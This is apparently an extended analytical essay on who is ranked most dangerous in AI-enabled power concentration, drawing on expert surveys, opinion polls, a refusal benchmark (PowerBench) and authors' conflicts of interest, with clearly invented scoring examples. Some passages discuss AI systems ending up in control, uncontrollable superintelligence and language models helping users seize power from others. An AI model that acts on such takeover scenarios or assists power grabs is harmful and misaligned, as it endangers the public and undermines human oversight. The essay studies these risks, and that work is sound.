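| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralization ranks fourth by average severity and third by chance of catastrophe, the position reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. It came second when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, with 23.5% including it, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The risk is near the top on every measure, but the differences are too small to support a precise order, since the 95% confidence interval for the 18% figure runs from about 12% to 25%.

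The 18% isn't comparable to Davidson's 10% because it is not an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup. The panel's scale rates an authoritarian takeover after democratic institutions break down as "severe", one level below catastrophic. To count as catastrophic, a takeover would have to involve a global collapse of democracy or a permanent authoritarian regime, so a coup in one country might not qualify. A financial loss of more than $100 billion does qualify, even if nobody seizes a government.

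The experts' comments suggest that they had different events in mind. One described a market that is already concentrated, pointing out that the ten largest companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of the S&P 500 index of large American firms. Another imagined companies and a state gaining power together, with three AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

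Precautions lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralization by seven percentage points, and from an AI race by about ten. One panel member thought power centralization might be the most persistent of the risks, because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues likewise attribute its persistence partly to feedback between commercial and political power, which safety work on the models can't remove. Hadshar similarly describes how wealth and political influence reinforce each other.

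### Vulnerable and responsible actors

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk and how responsible each was for addressing it. These actors included developers of general-purpose AI, companies that supply computing power, governments and ordinary users. The experts agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralization. For nearly all the risks, they assigned the most responsibility to general-purpose developers and to "governance actors", a category covering governments, regulators and standards bodies.

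The ranking roughly matches the company leaders and heads of state that Davidson and colleagues fear, but it measures responsibility rather than who is likely to take power. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the means to help, and how much it contributes to the harm. A high score could therefore go to a company that is gaining too much power or to a regulator that could stop it, and the single number doesn't distinguish them. The category of governance actors also combines presidents with standards committees, and the US government with China's.

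The panel assigned comparatively little responsibility to infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, but Brennan and colleagues make control of the cloud one of their main arguments against the technology companies. The two may disagree less than this suggests, because Google and Microsoft both run clouds and develop general-purpose models, so an expert who held them responsible could have put them in either category.

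About 79% of the experts who gave a region were from Europe or North America, and 17 people were from Asia. Only nine worked for frontier AI companies. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good general forecasters do.

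### What AI researchers think of authoritarian rulers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 survey, the researchers said how much concern each of 11 bad scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. One scenario, as quoted in Time's *Katja Grace*, was "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population".

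*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that more than half of the 2,778 respondents thought authoritarian control of the population deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts added in its summary that at least a third felt this way about every scenario, so widespread concern about one scenario means little without comparison to the others.

The latest results, which the project announced in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, allow that comparison. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the shares who saw cause for substantial or extreme concern:

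| Scenario | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers control their populations | 69–72% |
| Growing economic inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has the wrong goals | 46% |

Many more researchers were seriously concerned about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals. This seems to reverse the order implied by *AI 2027*, which treats AI systems as a greater danger than any human. But concern reflects both how likely and how severe researchers think a harm would be, so misuse may rank higher only because they think it more likely. In the same survey, the median researcher still gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of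 human power.

The scenarios also limit which actors a researcher could name. "Authoritarian rulers" suits someone who fears the CCP, and "dangerous groups" suits someone who fears terrorists. For someone who mostly feared an elected president or the head of an AI company, the closest match was the inequality scenario, in which AI benefits "certain individuals", according to Time. A high score for authoritarian rulers therefore doesn't show that researchers fear them more than company leaders.

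Researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, before Trump returned to office and long before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so it can't show whether either event changed their minds. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

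Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes a smaller, more recent online poll of 103 AI researchers, which the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Most respondents thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. This agrees with the AI Impacts results, though a poll of 103 volunteers is weak evidence of what the whole profession thinks.

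### American opinion on power and AI

Americans have clear views about which groups have too much power. For *Power of Groups* (2026), YouGov asked 2,170 adult US citizens about 40 groups in May 2026. Each person judged the present power of 20 groups chosen at random. The table shows results for five of the 40 groups.

| Group | Has a lot of political power | Has a lot of economic power | Should have less power |
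|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 75% | 81% | 62% |
| CEOs | 50% | 61% | 55% |
| Tech executives | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Bankers | 35% | 51% | 49% |
| Members of the military | 13% | 9% | 14% |

As many Americans want less power for bankers as for tech executives, so they seem to object to great wealth in general more than to technology companies in particular. That view is closer to Atal and colleagues' concern about individual owners than to Brennan and colleagues' concern about one industry. However, the groups overlap, and someone like Musk belongs to the first three.

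The poll wasn't about AI, and its list left out the president, Congress and foreign governments, so it can't show whether Americans would rather have a company or their own government in control of AI.

A later poll covered views on AI but not who would control it. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), from a conservative American outlet, reports on a survey of 2,064 US adults that the research firm Public First ran for Politico in mid-September. Of those surveyed, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 20% saw a significant risk that it would. While 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue. Support for a pause was 58% on the left and 44% on the right.

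These answers fit several rankings of actors. A person who fears company leaders might want a pause to restrain them, while another who fears China might oppose a pause because China could catch up. The poll doesn't show whether respondents had either motive. Both polls covered only the United States, so they don't show whether Brazilians or Indians, for example, would rank the US government ahead of China's government or Silicon Valley companies.

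### Whom language models help to gain power

People increasingly ask language models for advice, and a model that refuses some users more often than others treats those users' ambitions as more suspect. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) measured these differences by sending requests for help gaining or removing power to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones.

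The 576 requests fall into three equal groups. In self-empowerment, the user gains power and nobody loses it. In disempowerment, someone else loses power and the user gains none. In power grabbing, the user takes power from someone else, for example by getting a licence that a competitor holds. Another 192 requests, used as controls, shifted no power but touched on other things that models often refuse. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and its judgments matched those of the majority of human judges on 88% of a sample of 60 answers.

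On average, the models refused 3.1% of self-empowerment requests, 14.5% of disempowerment requests and 23.6% of power grabs. The order was the same for all 24 models. The refusal rate for power grabs also rose with the number of people who would lose power, from 13.8% for an individual to 41.3% for a whole society. Most people worried about coups would want this pattern, but on average the models still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society.

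To test for national bias, Martorell and colleagues gave the user and the other party different nationalities and then swapped them. The models were more willing to help foreigners take power from Americans than the reverse. The odds ratio was 0.84, so a model that refused the American 25% of the time would refuse the foreigner about 22% of the time. When nobody else lost power, the models slightly favoured American users.

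For China, the researchers found no overall bias, but the models resisted Chinese users who wanted to take power from China's allies or from neutral countries. The results were similar for American and Chinese models, so a developer's country didn't predict which side its model favoured.

These refusals imply a ranking of who should not gain power, with the people refused most often at the top. Martorell and colleagues separated the effect of the user's country from that of the target's and found that the bias came mostly from the models refusing least often when the target was American. The models may therefore be ranking possible victims by how much protection they need, rather than users by how dangerous they are, and they may protect Americans least because they treat them as already powerful.

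When the user claimed to be an AI agent rather than a person, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request, compared with a rise of about 40% for the controls. The models' refusals seem to fit the view of those who fear AI systems themselves more than any human, at least when the models have to choose whom to help. Language also affected refusals, but the bias differed by model and largely cancelled out across the 24.

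The national bias is small. When the researchers compared the American and Chinese sides, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, while individual models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%. Someone who wanted help with a power grab would gain far more by switching to a permissive model than by pretending to be from another country. Martorell and colleagues point out that a small bias could still add up if millions of people make such requests.

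PowerBench doesn't show who is likely to seize power, or whether a model's help would make an attempt succeed. Each request was a single message that named no method, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so a model might answer differently with reasoning on. The tested models also refuse some users, but a head of state with systems trained to obey him, or a chief executive with private access to a version that refuses nothing, would not face those refusals.

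## Whether authors' employers, funders and nationality predict their rankings

A language model's country of origin didn't predict which side it favoured in PowerBench, but human authors' rankings are easier to predict from their backgrounds. Those who run or invest in American technology companies tend to rank a rival state first, and Chinese officials and scholars tend to rank the United States first. Readers could reasonably suspect some of these authors of defending their own interests.

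### The authors' ties

The table covers ten authors or groups of authors and their ties around the time they published. Several only imply which actor they rank first.

| Author | Employer or backer | Base | Commercial or government ties | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic, which he runs | United States | Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million | The CCP |
| Aschenbrenner | His own investment firm | United States | Firm invests on the theme of AGI | The CCP |
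| Hendrycks and colleagues | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and Schmidt's own ventures | United States | Scale AI sells to the Pentagon | Any state that seeks a monopoly |
| Davidson and colleagues | Forethought and Open Philanthropy | Mostly Britain | Forethought advises AI companies | Heads of state, AI company leaders and military officials, in no order |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI Futures Project, a non-profit | United States | Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI | AI systems, then American insiders |
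| Brennan and colleagues | AI Now Institute | United States | Two of the three had advised the Federal Trade Commission | Large technology companies |
| Varoufakis | Writer and politician | Greece | Former finance minister | Owners of cloud capital |
| Rozenshtein | University of Minnesota | United States | Former Justice Department lawyer | The American president |
| Cai | Fudan University, a state university | China | Wrote for the Communist Party's main journal | The United States |
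| Xi | The Chinese state | China | Leads the party and the state | The United States, without naming it |

Aschenbrenner has the most direct commercial tie. His essay helped launch a hedge fund of the same name, according to Fortune (2026), and by 2025 he controlled more than $1.5 billion in investments. The first backers included Nat Friedman, who now leads AI products at Meta, and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. Aschenbrenner named the firm's backers on his personal website, according to a report quoted in *caruso's quick takes*, a set of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum.

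Hendrycks's co-authors also had money at stake. Schmidt had invested in Anthropic in 2021 and funded a maker of military drones. Scale AI, which Wang ran, won a Pentagon contract for AI-assisted military planning the month their paper came out. The paper says that AI-enabled weapons and AI in command and control are increasingly essential to military strength. Companies like these would profit if governments agreed.

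The Forethought authors' ties are mostly to philanthropy. Forethought's *Lukas Finnveden* page lists him as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson had also worked there and at the UK's AI Security Institute. Forethought started with money from two wealthy donors it didn't name. It has since raised $5.2 million in twelve months from private donors and institutions, according to its fundraising page, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*.

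### The pattern and its exceptions

The three Western rankings whose authors had money in AI or defence companies all put rival states first. None of the other five Western rankings puts Beijing first. The eight variously put rival states, office-holders, AI systems, companies and their owners first. Among Western authors, business ties therefore predict the ranking better than nationality does. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to have the strongest AI, grew up in Germany. Both Chinese rankings put the United States first.

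Some authors warn about actors close to themselves. Amodei lists AI companies as a danger, and ranks the democracies that buy from Anthropic as a greater one. Rozenshtein, a former US government lawyer, fears the presidency most. Hendrycks and his co-authors, one of whom ran Scale AI, oppose a national superintelligence project, although the company might have won contracts from it.

Funders also predict rankings less well than one might expect. Open Philanthropy employed Finnveden and, earlier, Davidson, and it gave grants to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. People connected to it published one paper about the danger from presidents and chief executives and another about the danger from any state seeking a monopoly. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, yet Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of such companies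 among the people most likely to stage a coup.

An author's interests may explain how large a danger they describe better than whom they rank as most dangerous. Aschenbrenner's fund profits if AI becomes enormously important, whichever country leads. Anthropic raises money more easily if investors expect "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* asked donors for $3.9 million, partly for follow-up work on AI-enabled coups, so Forethought gains if donors think coups are likely. All three have a reason to believe that AI will be very powerful, and all assume it. But that doesn't explain why Amodei ranks the CCP first and Davidson worries most about office-holders.

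### Why an author's interest doesn't refute the argument

Rejecting a claim because of who made it is known as the genetic fallacy. Aschenbrenner, for example, cites the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do, and his investments don't change what happened in that war. Readers can also judge for themselves whether the war is a good guide to a contest between nuclear powers.

The same applies to Amodei's case for a chip ban. Anthropic would benefit if Chinese competitors couldn't buy Nvidia's chips. But his case depends on whether chips are the main bottleneck and how soon Huawei can produce enough of them, and people with no stake in Anthropic can investigate both.

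An author's interests matter more when readers have to take the author's word. Amodei writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help. He bases this partly on what he has seen inside Anthropic, including the progress of models due in the next few months, which outsiders couldn't see when he wrote. He knows more than his readers about this, but he also gains more if they believe him. A careful reader would take his claim seriously but want confirmation from somebody outside the company.

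Interests can also affect an argument in which every statement is true. Suppose ten facts bear on whether China is the greatest danger, five on each side, and an author reports only the five that favour his view. Checking them would reveal no errors, but readers who know he would have found five such facts whether or not he was right should be much less impressed. They should look for the missing five in texts by people with the opposite interest. For instance, Chinese government papers describe American sanctions in detail, and Anthropic's papers describe Chinese surveillance.

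### An example with invented numbers

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an author's bare statement should change their mind. The reader multiplies their initial odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the author would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that the author would make it if the claim were false.

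Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a certain rival state is the greatest threat. An author with an interest in blaming that state would name it with probability 0.9 whether or not it is the greatest threat. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the author's statement should leave the reader's estimate at one in three.

A disinterested author would name the rival with probability 0.8 if it is the greatest threat and 0.2 if it isn't. If such an author names the rival, the odds that it is the greatest threat rise fourfold, from 1:2 to 2:1, which is a probability of about 67%.

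Readers seldom know which kind of author they are reading. If the two kinds are equally likely, the probability of the statement is 0.85 when the claim is true and 0.55 when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, which raises the chance that the claim is true to only 44%.

The ratio of 1 for the interested author doesn't count against the claim. Concluding that the rival must be harmless because an interested author blamed it would be as large a mistake as believing the author completely. The ratio also applies only to the bare statement, so if the author gives a good argument, the reader should take that into account too.

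Several authors who agree are stronger evidence than one only if they reached their views separately. Two independent, disinterested authors would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the chance to 89%. If the second had adopted the first one's view, the two together would multiply the odds by only 4. This is a problem for the coup thesis because many of the people who endorse it know one another. Forethought publishes a testimonial in which Joe Carlsmith, who used to work at Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, says he is especially excited about the coup report. His approval is some evidence for the thesis, but weaker evidence than a stranger's would be.

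### Statements against interest

Lawyers call the opposite case a statement against interest. American courts can sometimes admit what an absent person said out of court if it was so damaging to that person's own interests that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it.

The interested author in the example names the rival 90% of the time, which leaves 10% for everyone else. If he would name his own industry 9% of the time when it is the greatest threat and 1% of the time when it isn't, then a reader who gave that industry a one in three chance of being the greatest threat should raise the chance to about 82% after he names it. A rare admission from an interested author can therefore be stronger evidence than a disinterested author's opinion.

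Amodei's placement of AI companies in his fourth and last tier is the clearest candidate in the table for a ranking influenced by an employer. He says the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny". An AI company's chief executive has reasons not to say this, so it is good evidence that he thinks the companies are dangerous. His ranking is much weaker evidence that they belong in last place, because we would expect a chief executive to put his own industry there.

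The inference also depends on knowing the author's interest. Critics of Anthropic think its warnings help its business. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses it of exaggerating risks to win rules that would mainly burden open models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also accused the company of stoking fear to influence regulators. Amodei rejects these accusations.

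If the critics are right, a company head might name his own industry for commercial reasons even when it isn't the greatest threat. If the probability of that is 0.05 rather than 0.01, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, and a reader's probability that the industry is the greatest threat would rise from one in three to only 47%. The result is sensitive to small changes because it depends on dividing one small number by another, and nobody has measured either.

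Actions that risk a loss are more convincing than words, because outsiders can see the risk. Amodei kept his two restrictions on military use although the Pentagon had threatened to blacklist his company. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the shares back. Both men seem to have believed what they said, though they could still be wrong.

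Former employees may have a grudge, too. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information, and he later wrote that American AI companies had terrible security. He may have been right, but his firing may also have made him harsher.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The belief may have led to the tie. Someone who already fears that China will win an AI race is more likely to start a company that supplies the American military, or a fund that invests in AI. An investor in Aschenbrenner's fund, quoted in Fortune's *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (2025), recalled asking him why he had chosen a hedge fund over a venture capital firm. The investor said Aschenbrenner answered that AGI would affect the economy so much that only the world's most liquid markets would let him take full advantage of it. On this account, his beliefs about AI led him to set up the fund.

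Dates can help distinguish the two explanations. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority, nine months before Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement therefore can't have caused that view, though it could have made the view harder to abandon. The dates aren't conclusive, however, since American agencies were already using Claude in 2024.

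Authors also rely on different sources. Much of what English-language writers know about the ambitions and disputes of American AI companies comes from whistleblowers, leaks and lawsuits, as with Sutskever's email about an "AGI dictatorship". No comparable documents in English cover Alibaba or DeepSeek. A writer could therefore describe in detail how an American chief executive might take power but have little to say about a Chinese one, without favouring either country.

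English-language readers may also miss arguments made in other languages. In *chanamessinger's shortform*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, chanamessinger reports not having seen a Chinese version of Aschenbrenner's essay. Perhaps nobody in China has written one, which would suggest that Chinese writers are less keen on a race. Or perhaps somebody has and it didn't reach an English-language forum, in which case its absence there wouldn't be evidence of their views.

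In China, censorship alone could produce the whole pattern. A Chinese professor who ranked the CCP first could not publish that ranking in a party journal. In 2020 the law professor Xu Zhangrun published an essay attacking Xi's rule, including its digital surveillance. Police detained him for several days that July, and Tsinghua University dismissed him.

A ranking published in Qiushi therefore provides almost no evidence about which country is worse, and neither does the absence of criticism of Beijing. Smaller departures from the official line are more informative. One example is Hu's demand that people resist the seizure of data by "any country", because she could easily have blamed only the United States.

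Western authors don't face that kind of punishment, but they do need money. Funders can influence which rankings become well known by choosing among people who already hold different views, without asking anyone to change what they write. Longview, a philanthropic adviser, and Coefficient Giving both evaluated Forethought and recommended it to donors. An equally careful group that ranked landlords or churches as the main danger would probably not have had the same help.

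Forethought planned to continue working with AI companies on protection against power grabs in 2026, and to facilitate technical research on detecting secret loyalties. It planned to hand its work on military command structures to organisations better placed to do it. Its future publications may therefore cover company leaders more and presidents less, although Davidson thinks a president has the easier route to a coup. That shift would reflect a division of labour, so it would not be evidence that Forethought had changed its mind about who is most likely to take power.

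### What a small table can't settle

Ten rows are too few for a statistical test, and they aren't a random sample. They include the rankings that attracted the most attention, and people with powerful employers or rich backers attract attention more easily. Including rankings by lesser-known people, such as an American engineer who feared the US government or a Chinese student abroad who feared the Chinese government, might have reduced the apparent effect of nationality.

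Several possible explanations also apply to the same authors. Cai is Chinese, works for a state university, reads and writes mainly in Chinese and publishes under censorship, so we can't tell from her ranking which of these matters. Chinese scholars who work outside China would be a better test, since they share her nationality but don't work for a Chinese state university or face the same restrictions.

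Some ties are missing because nobody has disclosed them. When Forethought launched, a reader asked why it kept the names of its two donors private in a field with so many conflicts of interest. Unpaid advice, shares in private companies and hopes of a government job are even harder to detect. An author with no listed ties may have disclosed less than an author with several, so readers who discount rankings only for known ties will penalise people for being open.

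Comparing one person's rankings before and after a job change would be more informative than comparing different people's rankings. If an author who moved from a research group to an AI company began to rank companies lower, and those who stayed didn't, the employer would be the most likely explanation. Carlsmith's testimonial is weak evidence of the opposite, since the report he praises warns about the heads of companies like the one he joined. But he may have written the testimonial before he moved, and it isn't a ranking.

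## How the same facts yield different rankings

Two authors could rank different actors first even if neither had an employer to please. Amodei and Davidson accept many of the same facts about obedient machines, weak checks on power in China and the companies' lack of armies, yet rank different actors highest.

The table compares ten rankings. Several entries are inferences because most of the sources don't state an order. The table omits surveys because they mostly have people rank risks rather than actors.

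| Author | Question asked | Unit | Time horizon | Heaviest factor | Top actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Whose use of AI to seize or keep power would be worst? | Mixed: a party, groups of states, companies | The next several years | AI ability combined with autocracy and surveillance | The CCP |
| Aschenbrenner | Who must not get superintelligence first? | Country | From about 2027 | A lead in AI held by a dictatorship | The CCP |
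| Hendrycks and colleagues | Which bids for power would endanger every state? | Country | Already under way | The prospect of a monopoly on advanced AI | Any state that seeks one |
| Davidson and colleagues | Who could seize a state with AI's help? | Office | No date, once AI beats top experts | Authority or access that makes AI serve one person | Heads of state, AI company leaders and military officials, in no order |
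| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Who ends up in control if AI improves very fast? | Mixed: AI systems, a committee | 2027 to about 2030 | Control of the leading AI project | AI systems, then American insiders |
| Rozenshtein | Whose lawful power could AI expand? | Office | Present and near future | Legal authority over the executive branch | The American president |
| Brennan and colleagues | Who gains from the way companies build and sell AI? | Company | Present | Control of cloud computing, data and customers | Large technology companies |
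| Varoufakis | Who owns the machines that shape behaviour? | Class of owners | Present | Ownership | Owners of cloud capital |
| Cai | Whose technology dominates other countries? | Country | Present | Place in the world order | The United States |
| Kulveit and colleagues | How could people lose influence without a coup? | Whole society | Gradual, no date | Competition to replace people with AI | None named |

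Only Amodei and Aschenbrenner name the same actor outright. They also ask similar questions about which government would do the most harm with a lead in AI over the next few years. Brennan and colleagues, Varoufakis, and Cai describe power that somebody already has, so they don't need forecasts to reach their conclusions. A reader could accept both Cai's account of who dominates today and Amodei's account of who would be worst in 2028 without contradiction.

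### An example with invented scores

None of these authors gives numerical weights to the risk factors. The scores below are invented to show how much the weights can matter. Each of four actors gets a score from 0 to 10 on four factors, and a higher score means more danger. The last two columns show weighted averages of these scores under two sets of weights, listed in the same order as the factors.

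| Actor | Control of frontier AI | Coercive power | Weakness of checks | Record of repression | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a democracy with frontier AI | 5 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6.1 | 5.15 |
| Ruler of an autocracy near the frontier | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Chief executive of a leading AI company | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
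| Ruler of an autocracy with rented datacentres | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

With the first weights, for example, the ruler of the autocracy near the frontier gets 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.8. That ruler ranks first, followed by the democracy's leader, the autocrat with rented datacentres and the chief executive, which matches Amodei's list. With the second weights, the chief executive moves from last to first, although the facts about each candidate are the same.

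The weights set how the factors trade off against each other. In the first set, an extra point of AI control adds as much danger as an extra point of coercive power. In the second, it adds as much as eight points of coercive power, so a company with the best AI and almost no force can outrank a state with a large army and slightly worse AI. The chief executive overtakes the autocrat when the weight on AI control reaches about 0.7, if the other three weights keep the proportions they have in either set.

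The ranking depends on the choice to average the four scores, which lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. Multiplying the scores instead would put the chief executive last.

### Can the leader of a democracy come first?

No choice of weights ranks the democracy's leader above the ruler of the autocracy near the frontier, who scores at least as high on every factor. If coercive power had all the weight, the two would tie at 9.

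Fears about the health of democracy don't change this. Like Kulveit and colleagues, the blogger thezvi argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical reply to Amodei, that AI could remove the foundations of democracy. If that happened and the elected leader's score for weak checks rose from 3 to 9, he would match the autocrat on that factor but still not exceed him on any. Someone who ranks an American president first must therefore dispute one of the other scores or add a factor.

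Critics are most likely to dispute the score for control of frontier AI. The leading companies are mostly American, and a president might be able to command them, so a critic could raise the democracy's leader from 5 to 8. With weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, he then gets 8.4 and the autocrat gets 7.2, but these weights ignore checks and repression. With the weights that match Amodei's order, he gets 7.3 and still trails the autocrat's 7.8. To pass the autocrat, he would need a score above 9.25 for AI control. That is higher than the chief executive's score, and few people would claim that a president controls frontier AI more fully than the person who runs the company that makes it.

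Adding a factor may be easier to defend. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* proposes judging countries by whether they are aggressive, but it isn't obvious whether China or the United States would score higher. China has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. But China threatens Taiwan. Authors could therefore reach opposite scores depending on whether they count past wars or present threats.

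Another possible factor is what a seizure of power would destroy, which was Davidson's reason for calling an American coup especially bad. By that reasoning, strong checks make a coup worse, although they also make it less likely. If the third factor becomes "checks that could be lost", the democracy's leader scores 7 instead of 3, and the autocrat scores 1 instead of 9. With weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the democracy's leader comes first with 7.0 against 6.2. The two authors could agree about how strong American courts are, and one could still rank an American leader higher because of it while the other ranks that leader lower.

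### Disagreements about the question

Most of the added factors change the question. thezvi thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He agrees with Amodei about refusing to sell chips to China, so he isn't defending the CCP. But he objects to Amodei treating power over other countries as worse than repression at home, because countries have used nearly every technology to gain power over one another and he thinks this isn't always bad.

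Part of the disagreement is about values, since no measurement can show whether harm to a country's own citizens matters more than harm to foreigners. Evidence can show whether two authors disagree about anything else. Someone could ask Amodei, Davidson and Cai to rank the same four actors over the same ten years, once by likelihood, once by severity and once by how far policy could restrain them. If each of them gave the same three lists, they would disagree only about which list was worth publishing. A few questions about named actors would be a small addition to an expert survey like that of Saeri and colleagues. Cai might not be able to answer freely, and an answer given in private could differ from a published one.

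### Disagreements about the scores

Evidence helps most with the scores, because they describe what actors already have. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best available test of how far an American president controls frontier AI. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company but blacklisted it instead. If they had used the act and the courts had allowed it, a score of 8 would look reasonable. Since they didn't, a score nearer 5 seems fairer for now. An order compelling a company to hand over a model, or to train one to obey the president, would be a strong reason to raise the score.

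The autocrat's 6 is uncertain for a different reason, which is that it depends on what control of frontier AI means. The figures that Anthropic cited for Huawei's chip production suggest that China is well behind in computing power. But in an essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Amodei wrote that China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses of AI even if the two countries' systems were equally good. China's score should be lower than America's if control means having the best model, but it might be higher if control means being able to use AI in an army. If both leaders were given an 8, they would tie at 8.4 in the calculation that had put the democracy's leader first.

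Analysts could reduce this uncertainty by counting chips, comparing models on the same tests and recording which military units use AI. Information about military use is hard to get for any country, especially China.

Outsiders know least about the chief executive. His score of 5 for weak checks depends on whether the board can remove him, whether anyone can use the models without leaving logs, and whether employees would notice a change to the training data. In September, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and they could investigate the last two. Lowering his score would be justified if they found that nobody can run an unmonitored copy, and raising it would be justified if they found that several executives can.

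Some factors also overlap. A ruler who faces no independent court can repress people more easily, so scoring both weak checks and repression partly counts the same thing twice. In the invented example, dropping repression and giving weak checks a weight of 0.2 leaves the four actors in the same order, with scores of 7.8, 6.2, 5.4 and 5.0. Anyone who publishes a ranking with scores could run the same test, and a ranking that changed when two similar factors were merged would deserve little trust.

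### Disagreements about the weights

thezvi called it "Curious" that Amodei ranks AI companies fourth, below the autocracies with datacentres. He thinks that if AI does what its users want, the advantage goes to whoever has the most AI "geniuses" willing to cooperate, together with access to capital. That puts nearly all the weight on AI control and adds wealth as a factor. Amodei instead stresses that companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. The two don't need to disagree about what any company owns or can do today.

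Past coups support Amodei's weights, since generals and presidents, not arms manufacturers, staged most of them. But those coups happened when force depended on soldiers, so they don't show what would matter if it no longer did.

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had AI that the government wanted but couldn't make the Pentagon do anything. That also supports giving coercive power at least as much weight as control of AI in 2026. It is weak evidence about a time when AI can run weapons or disable an army's networks.

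The most useful evidence would come from how armies control their weapons. If soldiers stay in charge of them, a company leader would still need many people to follow him, however good his software. If armies buy weapons that work without soldiers, it would matter most who can change the software after delivery. A military that wrote and controlled its own updates would leave most of the power with the state, while one that relied on a single supplier's updates would give that supplier some of the coercive power scored at 1 in the example.

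Tabletop exercises could test the weights sooner. Organisers might run the same political crisis several times, changing only whether the company's lead in AI is one month, six months or two years. If the players representing the company won only with a two-year lead, that would suggest a modest weight for AI control. Players' beliefs about AI would affect the results, so organisers would need players who disagree about it.

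### Disagreements about the pace of AI progress

People who expect fast AI progress give more weight to control of frontier AI when they rank actors. If a lead of a few months is decisive, little else matters, but if progress is slow, armies, laws and money remain important. Among the doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe, supporters of dominance and extinction both expect fast progress but disagree about whether people can control superintelligent AI. If people can't control it, every ranking of human actors has the wrong one at the top, because the AI would end up with power.

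"Pace" can mean either how soon very capable AI arrives or how quickly it improves afterwards. In January 2026 Amodei thought such AI could be one or two years away, though he expected many of its effects on society to take a few years longer. thezvi gives less than a 10% chance that it arrives by the end of 2027, but he expects much faster change after that than Amodei does, because the AI would immediately start building better AI. He thinks it is mostly the wrong question to ask what such AI would do if its abilities stayed the same for several years.

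Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will improve afterward can affect a ranking in opposite ways. A later arrival gives China time to build its own chips and rival companies time to catch up, so today's leaders matter less. Faster improvement after arrival helps whoever is ahead at that moment, which could be a company that hardly anyone worries about now.

Someone unsure about pace can combine the two sets of weights in the invented example by treating the first as right if progress is slow and the second as right if it is fast. As the chance of fast progress rises from zero to 100%, the autocrat's expected score falls from 7.8 to 6.6, while the chief executive's rises from 4.6 to 7.6. The chief executive comes first only if that chance is above about 76%. At even odds, the autocrat leads 7.2 to 6.1. A person can therefore take the possibility of an intelligence explosion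 seriously and still reasonably rank a government first.

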